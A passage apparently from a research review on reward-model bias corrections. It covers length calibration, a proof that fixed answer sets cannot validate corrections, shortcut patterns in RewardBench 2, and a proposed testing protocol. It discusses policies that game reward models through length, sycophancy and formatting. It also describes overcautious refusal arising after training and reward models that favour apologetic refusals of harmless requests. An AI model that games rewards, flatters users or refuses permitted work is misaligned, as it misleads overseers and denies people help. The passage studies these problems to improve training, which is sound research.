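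The experiment used a small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The four runs at the highest penalty also differed considerably, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52. But Miao and colleagues (2025) saw something similar when they trained three larger models with a length penalty and a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was overcautious refusal. They showed this with examples but didn't compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

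### Why a correction can pass its test and still fail

Researchers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, most of which other models wrote. A correction that removes a bias in those answers may not remove it in the different answers the policy then produces.

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this with a calibration method from Huang and colleagues (2025), which estimates how scores rise with length across many answers and subtracts that trend. They applied it to five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest.

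Calibration reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to the general requests in AlpacaEval. But best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116 for the general requests and from 0.076 to 0.096 for school maths problems. After calibration, four of the five reward models tended to score shorter answers higher on the general requests, and all five tended to score longer answers higher on the maths problems.

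Suppose, for example, that the reward model gives higher scores to essays, which are also longer than answers to factual questions. Across the whole collection, the score rises by 1 point per 100 words, but among answers to any single prompt it rises by only 0.2. Subtracting the overall trend removes the link between length and score in the collection, but it penalizes longer answers to the same prompt by 0.8 points per 100 words. A test on the whole collection would then show no length bias, even though best-of-n sampling would pick answers that were too short.

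In the real test, calibration mostly had small effects on quality. Answers picked after calibration won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-corrected comparisons with those picked before, depending on the reward model. But for one reward model, the accuracy of the chosen maths answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested Fein and colleagues' method of removing a feature's signal from a reward model's internal activity. It was better at removing the preference for length among answers to the same general request. It improved the answers chosen using four reward models, but those chosen using the fifth won only 46.2% of comparisons. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so this wasn't an independent test of the method, though they reported its failure.

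### What a fixed set of answers cannot reveal

The same team proves that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a good correction from a bad one. A simplified version of their set-up shows why. Suppose the features of the starting policy's answers follow a joint normal distribution, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Training then changes the average of each feature by

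covariance of the feature with the reward / β.

If the reward includes half a point for each unit of length, removing that bonus changes the average of any other feature by

−0.5 × covariance of the feature with length / β.

The effect therefore depends on how features correlate in the starting policy's answers. If its longer answers tend to be less confident, the covariance is negative, and removing the length bonus makes the trained policy more confident. If its longer answers tend to be better, removing the bonus lowers quality. The table shows four possible results of the same correction to the same reward model.

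| Longer answers from the starting policy tend to be | Confidence after the correction | Quality after the correction | Name for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and equally confident | Same | Higher | Successful mitigation |
| Worse, and less confident | Higher | Higher | Contaminated success |
| Better, and less confident | Higher | Lower | Bias substitution |
| Better, and equally confident | Same | Lower | Overcorrection |

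Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases like these that differ only in the starting policy. The reward model, the correction and the answers used to check it are identical, so any score based on those answers is also identical, even if the person calculating it knows exactly how good every answer is. Adding features or cleverer measurements doesn't help as long as the answers come from the same fixed set.

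The proof shows that such a score can be misleading, but not how often. The score is presumably less misleading when the answers in the fixed set closely resemble the policy's than when unrelated models wrote them.

A second result gives a sufficient test. The developer trains one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compares their answers on real quality and on every other shortcut feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those two measurements define the four results. In practice, it is hard to measure real quality and to know which features to include.

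Under the definitions, any change in another shortcut feature also counts as a problem, whether that feature increases or decreases. If removing the length bonus also made a policy less flattering, the result would be classed as a contaminated success, even though most developers would welcome the change.

### What the published tests measured

None of the 30 works in the survey reported enough to establish a successful correction by this standard. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-64 tests described above. Another twelve reported better answers from a trained policy or from best-of-n sampling, but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a new shortcut. The remaining thirteen either didn't measure the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers or didn't isolate it.

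This doesn't mean that 30 corrections failed. Some of the twelve probably did what their developers wanted, and a developer may reasonably accept a slight increase in one shortcut for a large improvement in quality. But Lamparth and colleagues found no work that measured confidence in a trained policy's answers, though shortening answers probably affects it.

Length may also be connected to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts collected by Cheng and colleagues, in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. If that holds for a policy in training, a length penalty would favour endorsement. However, the association disappeared when the researchers measured endorsement using the models'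 separate one-word verdicts, and the length penalty in their own experiment didn't increase sycophancy. In contrast, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy that learned to exploit either length or sycophancy also showed more of the other.

### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for reward models use fixed sets of answers, so the proof applies to them. RewardBench 2 has six parts, and in most of them a reward model has to score one good answer above three worse ones. In the Ties part, where several answers are equally correct, the sizes of the score gaps also matter. RM-Bench, which tests for style bias, includes pairs in which the worse answer is longer or has more formatting.

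These tests can expose a faulty reward model. A reward model that prefers a long wrong answer to a short correct one in RM-Bench is likely to do the same in training. A good score is weaker evidence that the reward model is sound, because the policy may produce errors in training that the benchmark's answers don't contain.

Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one that studied how people check code) that tested how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of a policy optimised against it. Wen's team trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, then optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict policy quality, but reward models with similar accuracy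 led to quite different policies.

Ivison and colleagues (2024) compared four reward models trained from Tulu 2. The one with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average performance, while one that scored 73.6 produced the best. The averages differed by only 1.2 points and came from single runs, so the order could be partly due to chance. The RewardBench 2 paper also found that a reward model with a high score may not work well in PPO when it and the policy come from different model families.

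Most benchmarks measure only how a reward model ranks responses, not the size of its scores, which affects how strongly training pushes the policy. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore seem to reduce a bias when it has only weakened training. Reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction would show whether they shrank.

Surface features can also reveal the right answers in a benchmark. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated search for such features. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, written as short pieces of code that return true or false. The search then runs every pattern on the data, keeps those that predict the label, and rechecks them on held-out examples.

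They ran this search separately on each part of RewardBench 2. In the safety part, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal. Answers with this pattern had 161 times the odds of being right that other answers had, and essentially all of them were right. Markdown headers predicted the label in the factuality part, and a teacher-like opening predicted it in the maths part. Length remained predictive even in Ties. In a part that tests precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

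In the part called Focus, the rejected answers tended to be longer and more heavily formatted, the opposite of the pattern in most preference data. A correction that only penalised long, formatted answers could therefore raise a reward model's score on Focus without making it better at judging content.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward models on these patterns, so their results don't show that any reward model uses them. In their work on other tasks, models didn't always rely on the patterns found in the data. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one pattern had an odds ratio of 10, but neither of the two language models relied on it. When the researchers removed words associated with positive or negative reviews while keeping the meaning, a classifier's predictions didn't change significantly. They argue that people normally use such words to express an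 opinion, so the link between the words and the label isn't a flaw in the data.

Apologetic refusals may be a similar case. If the right response to a dangerous request is to decline, many right answers will contain an apology. A reward model could do well on those questions by favoring apologies, and would then encourage the policy to refuse harmless requests too. Testing the reward model on dangerous requests declined without an apology, and on harmless requests refused with one, would show whether it favors apologies or appropriate refusals.

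Closer agreement with human labels doesn't prove that a correction worked either. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra pieces of information about each answer: its length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how similar it was to the prompt. On Anthropic's dataset, this raised the models' scores for distinguishing chosen answers from rejected ones. The scores rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of this information is relevant to quality, but length and refusal are also common shortcuts. When the labels favour a shortcut, a reward model that stops using it should agree with them less.

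### Testing a correction before using it

The evidence supports a test that begins with people whose choices weren't in the training data. They compare pairs of answers with matched content, such as a concise answer and a padded one with the same facts. Their choices show how strongly the reward model should favour each feature, so that the developer doesn't correct a preference that readers share. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 pairs per feature, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for a result near 50%, and 400 pairs would reduce it to about 5 points. For flattery and factual accuracy, the developer needs a standard other than popularity, such as expert checks or the judgement of people with no stake in the question.

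The developer then corrects the reward model and repeats the comparison on new pairs, preferably written by a different model from the one that wrote the training pairs. If the corrected reward model still scores padded answers higher, the developer has no reason to continue with it.

If the corrected reward model passes, the next step is to compare short training runs against the original and corrected rewards, using the same starting policy and rescaling the scores to the same spread. Best-of-n sampling takes less compute but may miss problems that appear only during reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with a starting policy from a different model family, since the same correction can help one policy and harm another. It is also worth running each version several times, because the results in their study varied considerably between runs.

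People or automatic checks that played no part in the reward should judge the quality of the new answers. The developer also needs to compare other features at the same time. Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and it is sensible to add refusals and formatting. Accuracy tests should include questions that the model answers in its own words, because the multiple-choice exam in their experiment did not reveal the damage.

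If quality falls, the developer can apply part of the correction, for instance by subtracting a quarter, half or three quarters of the length bonus. If one of these improves on the original, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something useful, and the developer needs a different method.

Even this test covers only the features that the developer thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues cite another team's audit of the reward model from their experiment, which found that the model rewarded made-up quotations from named officials and triple spaces between words. Few developers would think to measure triple spaces. A search like the one in UNMASK could look for patterns that become more common after training, and people can read a sample of the new answers for habits that no automatic search would identify.
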